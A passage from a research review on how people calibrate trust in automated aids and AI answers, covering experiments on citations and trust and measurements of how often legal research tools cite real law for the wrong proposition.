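The number of voices had no significant effect on how often students delegated each room to its system. Both groups used the living-room system less and, taken together, used the other rooms' systems more. Students therefore delegated according to each room's own record, whatever effect the voices had on the ratings.

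Other attempts to separate the parts have had mixed results. In work that Lopez and colleagues review, feedback on each component's performance stopped people trusting all the components equally, but a bad component still lowered trust in the good ones. Giving four drones different colours, sizes and wing shapes had no effect. In a 2023 experiment, people supervised three automated tasks that differed in appearance and function. When one became less reliable, people lost trust in that task only, but a coding problem in another task compromised the findings.

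Lopez and colleagues suggest some reasons for the disagreement. Many of the experiments that found system-wide trust put people under time pressure or gave them a second task, and most tested novices for about an hour. Three experiments that ran over several days, including Lee and Moray's, were among the few to find component-specific trust. Perhaps people learn to tell components apart when they have enough time and experience. If so, someone in a hurry who asks a chatbot one legal question is more likely to judge the answer as a whole than a lawyer who has used the tool for months.

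Researchers tend to classify any spillover between components as system-wide trust, even if people mostly judge the components separately. A person who lowers their trust in a bad aid by 30 points and in a good one by three would count as having system-wide trust, but is much closer to calibrated trust than someone who lowers their trust in both by 30.

### Does a good part raise trust in a bad one?

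The biggest difference between this research and the worry about AI answers is the direction of the effect. If one failing gauge makes people trust the working gauges less, they under-use gauges that work. The worry about AI answers is that accurate citations make people trust an unsound conclusion more. Evidence for the first effect doesn't establish the second, because people may react more strongly to failures than to successes.

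If people form one estimate for a whole system, as Keller and Rice suggest, we should expect them to trust its reliable parts too little and its unreliable parts too much. Suppose someone has eight aids, seven perfect and one 70% reliable, and averages their reliability to get about 96%. This person would underrate each perfect aid by only four percentage points but overrate the bad one by 26. In a mostly accurate system, the main result of averaging would be too much trust in the weak part. Readers could likewise trust a bad inference too much when it appears in an answer with seven correct citations.

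Ross tested both directions in an experiment with 329 people. Participants watched video from two feeds in a simulated search of an office building and decided whether each clip showed a terrorist, an unconscious civilian, a bomb or an empty room. Each feed had its own aid, whose recommendations participants could ignore. Some people had two aids that were 75% reliable, some had two that were 95% reliable, and some had one of each. Ross did not tell them how reliable the aids were. At the end, participants rated their trust in each aid on a nine-point scale, and Ross counted how often they had agreed with it.

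The last column below shows what would have happened if people with one weak aid and one strong aid had treated the two as a unit. It is the midpoint between the results for two weak aids and for two strong aids.

| | Paired with an equally reliable aid | Paired with the other kind | If people fully averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the 75% aid | 5.59 | 6.03 | 6.33 |
| Trust in the 95% aid | 7.07 | 6.84 | 6.33 |
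| Agreement with the 75% aid | 77% | 77% | 81% |
| Agreement with the 95% aid | 85% | 83% | 81% |

People rated the weak aid as more trustworthy when it was paired with a good aid, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = 0.24). This difference was statistically significant on a test that counted only effects in the predicted direction (p = 0.04), but would not have been on the more usual two-sided test. People agreed with the weak aid equally often in either pairing (g = 0.01). They agreed with the good aid slightly less often when it was paired with the weak one (g = 0.28), so their behaviour showed some spread of distrust but not of trust.

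Differences between groups make the rise in rated trust harder to interpret. Ross told some participants that the two aids were human teammates, others that they were robots of the same type, and others that they were different robots. If people were averaging their trust across the two aids, they should have done so most with identical robots, as Ross predicted. Instead, the rise was largest for supposed humans (g = 0.59) and absent for identical robots. The good teammate in the supposedly human pair also got higher ratings when the other was weak, whereas averaging would have lowered them, but this difference could easily be due to chance. With 33 people in each of these groups, the whole pattern might be noise.

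Ross's participants could also see the video, so they could judge for themselves whether an aid was right. A layperson reading a legal answer often can't judge its conclusion, and might rely more on the parts that are easy to check. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that trust doesn't spread to parts people can't judge. But it is the most direct test among these automation experiments, and it gives little support to the idea that people simply form one overall level of trust from everything a system does.

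### Cancers the software did not mark

Reading mammograms with software is closer to reading an AI answer, because experts have to interpret the images and the software may leave something out. Computer-aided detection marks areas of a mammogram that might be cancer, and a reader then decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 film readers the software's output along with mammograms from 60 cases, 30 of which contained cancer. They chose the cases so that the software's output was wrong for half of the cancers, far more than usual. Another 19 readers then reviewed the same cases without the software.

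Readers with the software recalled a significantly smaller share of the cancers than those without it. The gap was widest for cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. One explanation is that readers took the absence of a mark as a sign that an area was clear and searched it less carefully, which would be an error of omission. Different people took part in the two studies, so a general difference in skill may account for some of the gap, but it wouldn't easily explain why the gap was widest where the software had failed. Alberdi and colleagues concluded only that possible automation bias in this setting deserved further study.

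A reader who has confirmed the citations in a legal answer may similarly stop looking for exceptions the answer doesn't mention. But Alberdi and colleagues didn't vary how accurate the software's marks were. The readers in their study might have neglected unmarked areas because the marks they checked had proved accurate, which would be trust transfer, but they might also have left the searching to the software from the start.

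*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that came closer to testing the effect of a good record. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Radiologists rated a much smaller share of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

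| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These large effects show that people relied too much on the AI even though they were trained to judge the images themselves. Experience helped, but even the very experienced got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI system was simulated.

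The experiment doesn't show how much the ten correct suggestions contributed to the radiologists' trust, because every radiologist saw them. These early suggestions were also of the same kind as the later ones, so a radiologist who trusted the later ones because of them was judging the system by its record on the same task. Goldman recommends this, although ten cases is a short record. Someone who trusts a chatbot's legal conclusion because its rule number is right is assuming more, because finding a rule is a different task from applying it.

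### From one answer to another

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected data on how people who see a model's performance on one question change their beliefs about its performance on others, which they call the human generalization function. People's beliefs changed in predictable ways, but the models' abilities did not follow the same patterns. As a result, when mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them.

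An invented example shows how people could do worse with a stronger model. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, so a model is worth using only on questions it gets right more than 90% of the time. People have seen a weak model make silly mistakes, so they give it only 100 easy questions. It gets 95 right, and they gain 50 points. Then they see a stronger model answer something hard and conclude that it can handle 1,000 questions. It gets 850 right, and they lose 500 points. The stronger model may be better than the weak one on every question, but people also use it on questions it gets right less than 90% of the time. If a wrong answer lost only one point, they would gain 700 points from the stronger model and 90 from the weak one.

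This is closer to the worry about AI answers than the gauge experiments are, because it includes people who see a model succeed and then expect too much of it. A correct rule number could have the same effect as the hard question in the example, because a person who knew the number would probably get the deadline right too.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied how people generalise from one question to another, not from one part of an answer to the rest. They also looked at people in the aggregate, but a lawyer and a layperson might generalise differently, and people's habits may change as they learn what language models can do.

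Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan's data also cover generalisations from only one question at a time, whereas an AI answer may contain ten correct citations. They suggest that researchers could use Bayes' rule to work out how people respond to several questions, but only under assumptions that nobody had yet checked against data. It would matter whether people realise that ten correct citations from the same search tool are not ten independent successes.

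## Do citations make people trust claims that the sources do not support?

Experiments with gauges and voice assistants are only indirect evidence of how people read AI answers. Other researchers have added citations to such answers or removed them, then measured how much people trust the text or how often they accept its conclusion. Citations usually raise trust a little, even when they are irrelevant. Whether they lead people to accept more errors depends on what the sources contain and how many people open them.

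### Citations that few people looked at

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people type ten questions of their own into a website and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one with each answer, and some saw five. Just over half of those who saw citations got links from a web search on the answer, and the rest got random links from other people's questions. Each citation was a number in brackets that showed its web address when a participant moved the mouse over it.

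Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Citations raised trust by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and five raised it about as much as one. Participants looked at a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%).

After adjusting for age, politics and other traits, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but they didn't test whether the 0.13-point increase differed from zero. Judging by the group sizes, its standard error is about 0.1, so the increase could easily be due to chance. Their only direct comparison covers random citations that participants looked at. Participants trusted those answers slightly less than answers with no citations (7.55 against 7.73), but that difference could also be due to chance.

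A better argument for their conclusion is that people can't tell a random link from a relevant one without moving the mouse over the citation, and nobody did this for nine in ten of the cited answers. Most of the increase in trust must therefore have come from seeing a number in brackets, whether or not the link was relevant.

This also makes it puzzling that random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. If the difference came only from answers where people looked at the citations, ratings of those answers would have had to be about 2.7 points lower to pull the average down by 0.27. They were less than one point lower. The gap between relevant and random citations may be partly chance, because the analysis treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people. If ratings by the same person correlate at 0.3, the true standard errors are nearly twice the published ones.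 The effect of having citations would still be statistically significant, but the gap between relevant and random ones would not.

Participants who looked at citations tended to trust the answers less, but checking may not have caused the distrust. Participants chose what to check and may have picked answers they already doubted. Ding and colleagues were testing a theory that people monitor what they don't trust, so they expected this pattern and used trust to predict checking in their regression. They also compared participants' ratings of the answers before and after a check and found no significant change, even when the citation was random. To learn whether checking lowers trust, researchers would have to randomly assign who checks.

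The experiment measured trust rather than over-reliance, because nobody graded the answers. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) has stronger evidence on false citations, from a preregistered experiment with a representative US sample. Links and citations raised trust in AI search even when they were incorrect or invented. People who trusted AI search more also clicked more but spent less time evaluating the results, so people who click aren't necessarily checking carefully.

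The effect of citations on trust may be temporary. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with sources or a statement of the chatbot's confidence, and others had neither. These additions slightly changed how people saw the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. However, someone given the wrong deadline for an appeal may not find out until the real one has passed.

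Citations don't always raise trust, either. In an experiment on political chatbots, 66 self-described liberals and conservatives rated screenshots of six answers on topics such as gun laws and abortion. The chatbots were told to answer as a liberal, a moderate or a conservative, and half the answers included three citations. Citations made no significant difference to trust in the chatbots' performance or morality. But on a seven-point scale, participants rated performance about 0.55 points higher, and morality about 0.97 points higher, when an answer confirmed their views than when it challenged them.

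This result doesn't conflict much with Ding and colleagues' finding. An experiment with 66 people could easily miss an effect as small as theirs. Participants also saw the citations in a screenshot, so they couldn't open them, and people may care less about sources when a question depends on values.

### Sources that can expose an error

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether sources lead people to accept wrong answers. They gave 308 people eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them a response to each question from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, though participants didn't know the proportion. Responses came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages even when Theta was wrong, so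 a participant who opened them could often discover the error.

| | Without sources | With sources |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a right answer, no explanation | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Agreed with a right answer, with explanation | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with a wrong answer, no explanation | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Agreed with a wrong answer, with explanation | 82.8% | 76.9% |
| Confidence after a wrong answer, no explanation (1–7) | 4.92 | 5.43 |
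| Confidence after a wrong answer, with explanation (1–7) | 5.47 | 5.61 |

Sources reduced agreement with Theta's wrong answers by ten percentage points when there was no explanation and by six when there was one. They also made participants more confident in their own final answers, although more than two thirds of those answers were still wrong when Theta was wrong. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong unaided.

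Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people gave the right answer 37.0% of the time if they opened a source and 24.2% if they didn't. Opening a source may not have caused the whole difference, since participants chose when to do it. Even when people opened a source, 63% of their answers repeated Theta's mistake.

When participants had sources but opened none, they did slightly better on wrong answers than when they had no sources (24.2% against 19.5%). This gives no sign that just seeing sources made people accept more errors, though those who left sources unopened may have differed from the rest.

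*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) supports Kim and colleagues' result. In its experiments, citations showed the steps of the data analysis behind a chatbot's claim. With these citations, people rated correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than they did with no explanation.

Kim and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Ding and colleagues. Both found that citations make people feel surer, but a random link can't help anyone find an error in an answer, whereas Kim and colleagues' sources often could. The net effect of a citation depends on how many people open it. Suppose a citation makes readers who open it less likely to accept an error, and other readers more likely. If one reader in four opens it, roughly as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, citations reduce errors overall only if the benefit to each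 reader who opens it is more than three times the harm to each reader who doesn't. If one reader in ten opens it, the benefit has to be more than nine times the harm.

The source cited in the appeal example is real and relevant but does not apply. A reader who opens Rule 4(a)(1)(A) will find the 30-day limit there and may stop reading. Neither experiment used a source like this. Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy, but they did not test any.

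The study has some results on accurate details that accompany a wrong conclusion. One question was whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta's wrong response was yes, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer in this way. Participants agreed with 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent and about 73% when there was no explanation.

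Accurate details therefore didn't make the wrong conclusion more convincing than a bare assertion, and some participants used the details to catch the error. But about seven in ten accepted a conclusion that the text contradicted, even though noticing the contradiction took no expertise. The evidence comes from only three questions, and the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random. In a legal answer, a reader might also need a fact that isn't on the page to catch the error.

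Consistent explanations can make errors harder to notice. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who checked data that an AI tool had extracted from documents were less likely to detect errors when a language model explained the result. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked people which of two AI answers they found more trustworthy, and their choices did not always match the answers' quality.

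### What people look at when they check

In think-aloud studies, people describe what they are doing as they work. These studies are too small to show how common a habit is, but they help explain why people who check a claim might not notice that it is unsupported.

For *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026) observed 15 researchers using AI tools to explore literature and develop ideas. One said of an irrelevant reference, "I'm sure that's a real citation, but there really is no connection." Eight checked names, years and citations by hand, often more than once. These details are among the easiest to check. Some participants also read the abstract, which can at least show whether the paper is on topic.

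In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academics use chatbots for research they had already planned. Several came across sources whose titles or descriptions fitted the question but which did not support the claim. One participant said this was impossible to know without checking the paper, because the title was "quite relevant". Well-formatted references reassured some participants but made others suspicious, because they had seen chatbots invent references before.

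When people do check, they may not get independent evidence. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, studied 20 people using Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. Citations made its answers seem more trustworthy, though participants felt no need to check the citations. Those who did check facts often used the same sources as Copilot. A user who opens a cited page may notice that Copilot misrepresented it, but will still be misled if the page itself is wrong or incomplete.

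Participants probably check more when a researcher is watching. People opened sources 63.8% of the time in Kim and colleagues' earlier think-aloud study, compared with 25.8% in their main experiment, which was online. Most of the 1,000 AI users in Warren and colleagues' survey said they verify answers at least some of the time, but this may be true even if they check very few answers. In *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025), three of the designers and researchers interviewed said they hadn't thought to verify the AI's responses as they worked.

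A well-organised AI answer doesn't always persuade students that its details are right. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, analysed 10,536 ChatGPT messages from the accounts of 36 undergraduates. Some students accepted the structure of an answer while rejecting its specifics, a stance the paper calls "trust the form, verify the content".

But an answer's structure can reflect judgments too. An outline of the rules on appeals might have no heading for cases against the government, and a student who corrects every date in it may never notice that the heading is missing. Only seven of the 36 students expressed doubts or made checks of this kind in their chats, though others may have checked answers in ways the chats don't record.

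In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) gave 15 people hiring, financial or legal tasks to do with a chatbot. Eight had a relevant background. Participants said they most often weighed the flow of the reasoning and whether the answer was grounded in sources.

The researchers also secretly added flaws to some of the chatbot's responses. In 16 of 25 cases, their estimate of a participant's trust did not change, even though the screen showed a lower trustworthiness score for the system. The estimate depended mostly on whether participants accepted the responses, so some may have noticed a flaw but accepted the response anyway. Still, people may value good reasoning without being able to tell when reasoning is flawed, especially if they judge it by how well it flows.

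Finding an error doesn't always make people more wary. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland or Austria, about false but plausible output. Of these, 49% said such output had not changed their trust in language models, while 31% reported a significant loss of trust. Some said they trusted answers less when more was at stake, which is sensible but doesn't tell them which part of an answer to doubt.

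### Does a successful check make people look less closely?

None of these studies tested whether confirming one part of an answer makes people examine the rest less. The closest observation concerns a participant in Visani Scozzi and colleagues' study who was summarising a paper with ChatGPT. This person had received inaccurate quotations before, so they looked one up in the paper. They were satisfied with it and did not check the next two. The researchers suggest that a successful check can induce a "state of trust".

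The check was lenient, since the participant called the quotation correct even though it joined parts of two separate sentences. The participant may also have skipped the others to save time, and those were quotations too, not interpretations.

Ding and colleagues' data give little support to the idea. After people looked at a citation, whether relevant or random, their trust in later answers did not change significantly. But the researchers had few citation checks to analyse, and they asked about trust in the next answer, not how carefully people read the rest of the same answer.

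An experiment could test the idea with four versions of the appeal example. The answer would always give a 30-day deadline, and only the rule number and the opponent in the case would vary.

| | Private company: 30 days is right | Federal agency: 30 days is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule number | Accurate citation, sound conclusion | Accurate citation, unsound conclusion |
| Wrong rule number | Inaccurate citation, sound conclusion | Inaccurate citation, unsound conclusion |

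Each participant would get one version at random, along with the full text of Rule 4. They would first check whether the citation was correct and record the result. Then they would have a fixed time to decide whether the deadline was right and explain any mistake. The main measure would be how many participants noticed that 30 days was wrong for a case against a federal agency. Researchers could also record how long participants spent on the rule and whether they read the paragraph with the 60-day limit.

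The experiment also needs a group that sees the correct rule number but, instead of checking it, spends the same time on a neutral task, such as copying out the question. If a successful check reduces scrutiny, people who checked the correct number should catch fewer bad deadlines than this group. Comparing them only with people who found a wrong number would not isolate this effect, because finding the error might have made those people more alert.

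Even then, people might miss more errors simply because they had become readier to accept any answer. To tell this apart from poorer scrutiny, researchers would need to count how often people wrongly rejected the sound conclusion. A standard measure of how well people distinguish the two is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of people who reject the unsound conclusion, F is the share who reject the sound one, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. The figures below are invented.

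| | Reject the unsound conclusion | Reject the sound conclusion | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral task | 70% | 30% | 1.05 |
| Successful check, readier to accept anything | 50% | 15% | 1.04 |
| Successful check, poorer scrutiny | 50% | 30% | 0.52 |

People miss the same number of errors in the last two rows, but they are worse at telling a good conclusion from a bad one only in the last row. A warning might help people who are too ready to accept answers, while those who have stopped looking might need a reason to keep reading.

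People could reasonably scrutinize a claim less if they take accurate citations as a sign of a better system. To separate this from a halo effect, the researchers could tell half of the participants that separate software had supplied the citation, whether or not the conclusion was right. An accurate citation should then reassure those participants much less, unless a halo effect is at work.

Each person should judge only one answer, since finding a bad citation in one would make them more suspicious of the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share who catch the bad deadline, researchers would need about 390 people in each group. This is feasible, since Warren and colleagues recruited 5,151 people for their experiment. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with lawyers, who may know the 60-day rule but might still stop reading once they see a correct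 rule number.

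## How often do legal research tools cite real law for the wrong proposition?

Stopping after one successful check does a reader no harm if the rest of the answer is sound. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), by a group at Stanford and Yale, was the first careful measurement of how often answers from legal research tools are unsound. The group tested three commercial tools that search a legal database and write an answer with links to what they find. The tests ran between March and May 2024, so the results are out of date, but later researchers still use the paper's definitions.

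### The 2024 test

Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three legal research tools: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. For comparison, they put the same questions to GPT-4 without a search tool. They registered the questions publicly before the test, so they couldn't afterward pick only questions that made the tools look bad.

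Eighty questions covered general legal research, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 concerned law that differs between courts or had recently changed, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 had a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels.

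The researchers hand-scored every response for correctness, then the correct ones for groundedness. A response was incorrect if it contained any false information, and a refusal counted as neither correct nor incorrect. Suppose a tool rightly says that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. The response is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which held exactly that, ungrounded if it cites nothing, and misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a real case about police questioning.

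A response counted as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded. A fourth person relabelled 48 responses without seeing the first labels, and 85.4% of the new labels matched the originals.

| Tool | Accurate (correct and grounded) | Incomplete (refused or uncited) | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
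| Ask Practical Law AI | About 20% | 62% | More than 1 in 6 | Nearly half |

The last column leaves out incomplete responses. Ask Practical Law AI looks about as safe as Lexis+ AI on the overall rate only because it so often failed to give a full answer. It could search only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, not cases and statutes.

Westlaw's tool also wrote longer answers, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, and one false statement was enough to count a whole answer as hallucinated. If Lexis+ AI's errors were spread evenly over its words, answers as long as Westlaw's would have contained an error about 26% of the time. Length could therefore explain around half of the gap between the two tools' hallucination rates.

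People often misread the range of 17% to 33%. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), for instance, wrongly reports it as the share of responses with fabricated citations. The range also doesn't show what share of responses cite real law for the wrong proposition, because the researchers didn't score groundedness when the answer was incorrect.

Magesh and colleagues found that 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated responses involved an authority that did not apply, and 28% involved a reasoning error, such as misreading a relevant source. For Westlaw the figures were 23% and 61%. A response can have both problems, so together they affected between 6% and 11% of all Lexis+ AI's responses and between 20% and 28% of Westlaw's. These ranges are only a rough measure of how often the tools use real law wrongly, because poor searches can also produce real but irrelevant citations.

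None of these figures measures how often the tools get lawyers' everyday questions wrong, because the researchers chose hard questions to test the vendors' claim that searching a database had solved the problem.

### An overruled standard in a case that was still good law

The study's best-known example concerns abortion. Someone asked Lexis+ AI when the undue-burden standard applies. That standard came from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022 in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Courts now ask only whether a restriction has a rational basis. Lexis+ AI presented the old standard as current law and linked to another case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*.

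*Reynolds* is a real case, and no court had overturned it. LexisNexis's own citator, which tracks how later courts have treated a decision, showed a positive symbol beside it. The opinion also describes the undue-burden standard. A lawyer could have confirmed that the case existed and was still good law, found the passage the answer relied on, and still missed the error, which lay in the earlier case that the passage described.

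The researchers ran this query on Lexis+ AI before the main test, so its answer isn't part of the 17%. In the main test, Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake and cited three articles that all discuss the reversal of *Casey*. One had "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title, so a reader without legal training could have caught the error by looking at the list of sources.

The tools also made errors when they cited real cases on the right subject. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, the decision in which the state's supreme court struck that law down. Westlaw's tool said that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, but the court was only describing what the defendant company had announced.

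Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a proposition from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out any case with a warning flag. If so, a check meant to keep bad citations away from lawyers left the bad claim in the answer but removed the citation that could have alerted them to the problem.

### What "hallucination-free" meant

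LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The link to *Reynolds* was consistent with that claim if a hallucination is a link to a document that doesn't exist. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another used it for responses that sound plausible but are completely false.

Magesh and colleagues object that under the narrow definition, a tool could link to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question and still count as hallucination-free. Lexis+ AI did something similar when they asked it about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by a different judge, probably because the plaintiff's name was Luther.

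The narrow promise is useful because it saves the lawyer from checking whether each cited source exists. LexisNexis later said it was promising sound links, not perfection. But the promise covers only the part of an answer that anyone can check, and a buyer could easily think "hallucination-free" describes the whole answer.

The study calls errors like the *Reynolds* one "potentially more dangerous" than invented cases because they are harder to spot. This is a reasonable prediction about readers, but Magesh and colleagues tested only the tools, and the experiments on citations and trust did not use sources of this kind.

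### What later tests measured

LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study does not cover two newer products, Lexis Protégé (released in January 2025) and Westlaw's CoCounsel (released that August). Researchers have not put the same questions to these products. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reviews the main evaluations of legal AI and finds that they appear slowly and measure different things. In one, law professors compared AI answers about contract law with answers from other professors and generally preferred the AI's.

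Vals AI's *VLAIR* report on legal research, based on answers collected in July 2025, is the later study most like the 2024 one. Law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers. Lawyers and law librarians scored the responses without knowing who or what had written them. They scored accuracy separately from "authoritativeness", meaning how well relevant and valid sources supported the response.

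Three specialist legal tools averaged 80% for accuracy and 76% for their sources. ChatGPT with web search also scored 80% for accuracy but 70% for its sources. Lawyers working without generative AI scored 71% for accuracy, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Vals AI thinks the lawyers lost marks partly because their shorter answers left out elements of the reference answers. The lawyers still did better than the AI products on four of the ten question types, especially where the work needed context and judgment.

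These products got the law right slightly more often than they supported their answers with good sources, which is the opposite of giving perfect citations for a bad conclusion. ChatGPT was as accurate as the legal tools despite its weaker sources, so the quality of a product's sources was a poor guide to its accuracy, at least among these four.

The difference between Lexis+ AI's 65% and the 80% in Vals AI's study doesn't show that the tools improved. Vals AI used different questions and gave partial credit, and an answer with poor sources could still score well for accuracy. Vals AI also didn't report how many wrong answers had valid citations. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, and a third large vendor, vLex, withdrew before publication, as the rules allowed.

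Tests of the underlying models distinguish more clearly between whether a cited case exists and whether it supports the claim. Verma gave 14 model configurations a legal passage and the text it cited, and asked whether the citation was on point. The models caught at least 93% of the citations that had been altered to point to an unrelated case. When the altered citation gave the right case but the wrong page, they caught only 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

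One wrong page, from a case about Donald Trump's casinos, discussed competition among hotels in Atlantic City. It was cited for the claim that courts must read statements in context. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supplied a supporting quotation that was not on the page. For about two thirds of the wrong pages it accepted, GPT-5 wrote that the page expressly or explicitly stated something it didn't.

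Catch rates alone understate how much newer models improved at spotting wrong pages. GPT-4o caught 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and GPT-5 caught 56%, but GPT-4o also rejected 35% of the good citations, compared with 12% for GPT-5. On d′, which measures how well a model tells good citations from bad ones, GPT-4o scores about 0.7, GPT-5 about 1.3, and GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning about 1.4, so most of the improvement came between GPT-4o and GPT-5. A perfect score may be impossible, because legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels only 84% to 88% of the time, and some of the "wrong" pages may have supported the claim.

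In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu and colleagues planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from briefs and let models look things up before judging. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were correct, was 55.0%. That implies only about four in ten of its flags were correct. All five models struggled with the subtler kinds of error.

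Verma and Liu and colleagues tested how well models check citations, but a model might write citations better than it checks them. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested something closer to choosing an authority. The test used passages from court opinions that cite a case and describe its holding. The description was removed, and a model had to pick the right holding from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the right answer. A legal research tool is in much the same position when its search misses the controlling case.

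When the right holding was missing from the list, six generative models picked a wrong one in 38% to 86% of passages. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest error rate, at 38%, but it chose correctly 88% of the time when the right holding was always on the list. Among OpenAI's small models, the error rate with the right holding missing fell from 86% for GPT-4o-mini to 67% for the much newer GPT-6 Luna.

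Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, was more cautious. It picked a wrong holding in only 30% of the passages where no option was right, but it also rejected every option in 26% of the passages that had a right one. Demir tested mostly small, cheap models with little or no reasoning and no search, so the strongest systems of late 2026 would probably do better.

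There is no good evidence on whether the gap between existence and support has narrowed in the products that most American lawyers use. The models have become better at judging support since 2024, and Li and colleagues' results for Chinese law suggest that the gap can be small, since Deli_DR did about as well on support as on existence. Rerunning the 202 questions would help, but vendors have had time to fix those particular answers.

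Such errors still reach courts. Demir cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it did not support. These counts don't give a failure rate, which would require knowing how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. Models also still invent citations. Demir reports that in Liu and colleagues' tests, invented citations did not decline consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 produced more of them than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024.

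### Eight ways a claim can lack authority

Part of the trouble is that "support" covers several things. Taranukhin and Shwartz, who devised the appeal-deadline example, propose to score each claim for what they call warrant. They write it as a relation

W(c, a, k)

between a claim c, an authority a and a legal context k, which includes the place, the date, the court and the stage of the case. The claim has warrant if the authority exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current, and has the legal force that the answer gives it. Including k lets the relation treat the same 30-day answer differently for different opponents.

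Taranukhin and Shwartz apply the test only to consequential claims, meaning those that could change what a user does, such as a statement about a deadline or about who qualifies for a benefit. Their framework lists eight kinds of failure. In the table, the examples that name a product come from Magesh and colleagues, and the other two are Taranukhin and Shwartz's own.

| Failure | Example | Why common scores can miss it |
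|---|---|---|
| Existence | A made-up paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules (Westlaw) | Citation checks catch it, but may look for nothing else |
| Attribution | A Supreme Court case cited for the opposite of its holding (Westlaw) | The source is real and on topic |
| Authority status | Older lower-court rulings treated as if they left a point open that an appeals court had settled (Lexis+ AI) | Many scores ignore how much legal force a source has |
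| Jurisdiction | A California trial order treated as binding in British Columbia | The claim may be true somewhere else |
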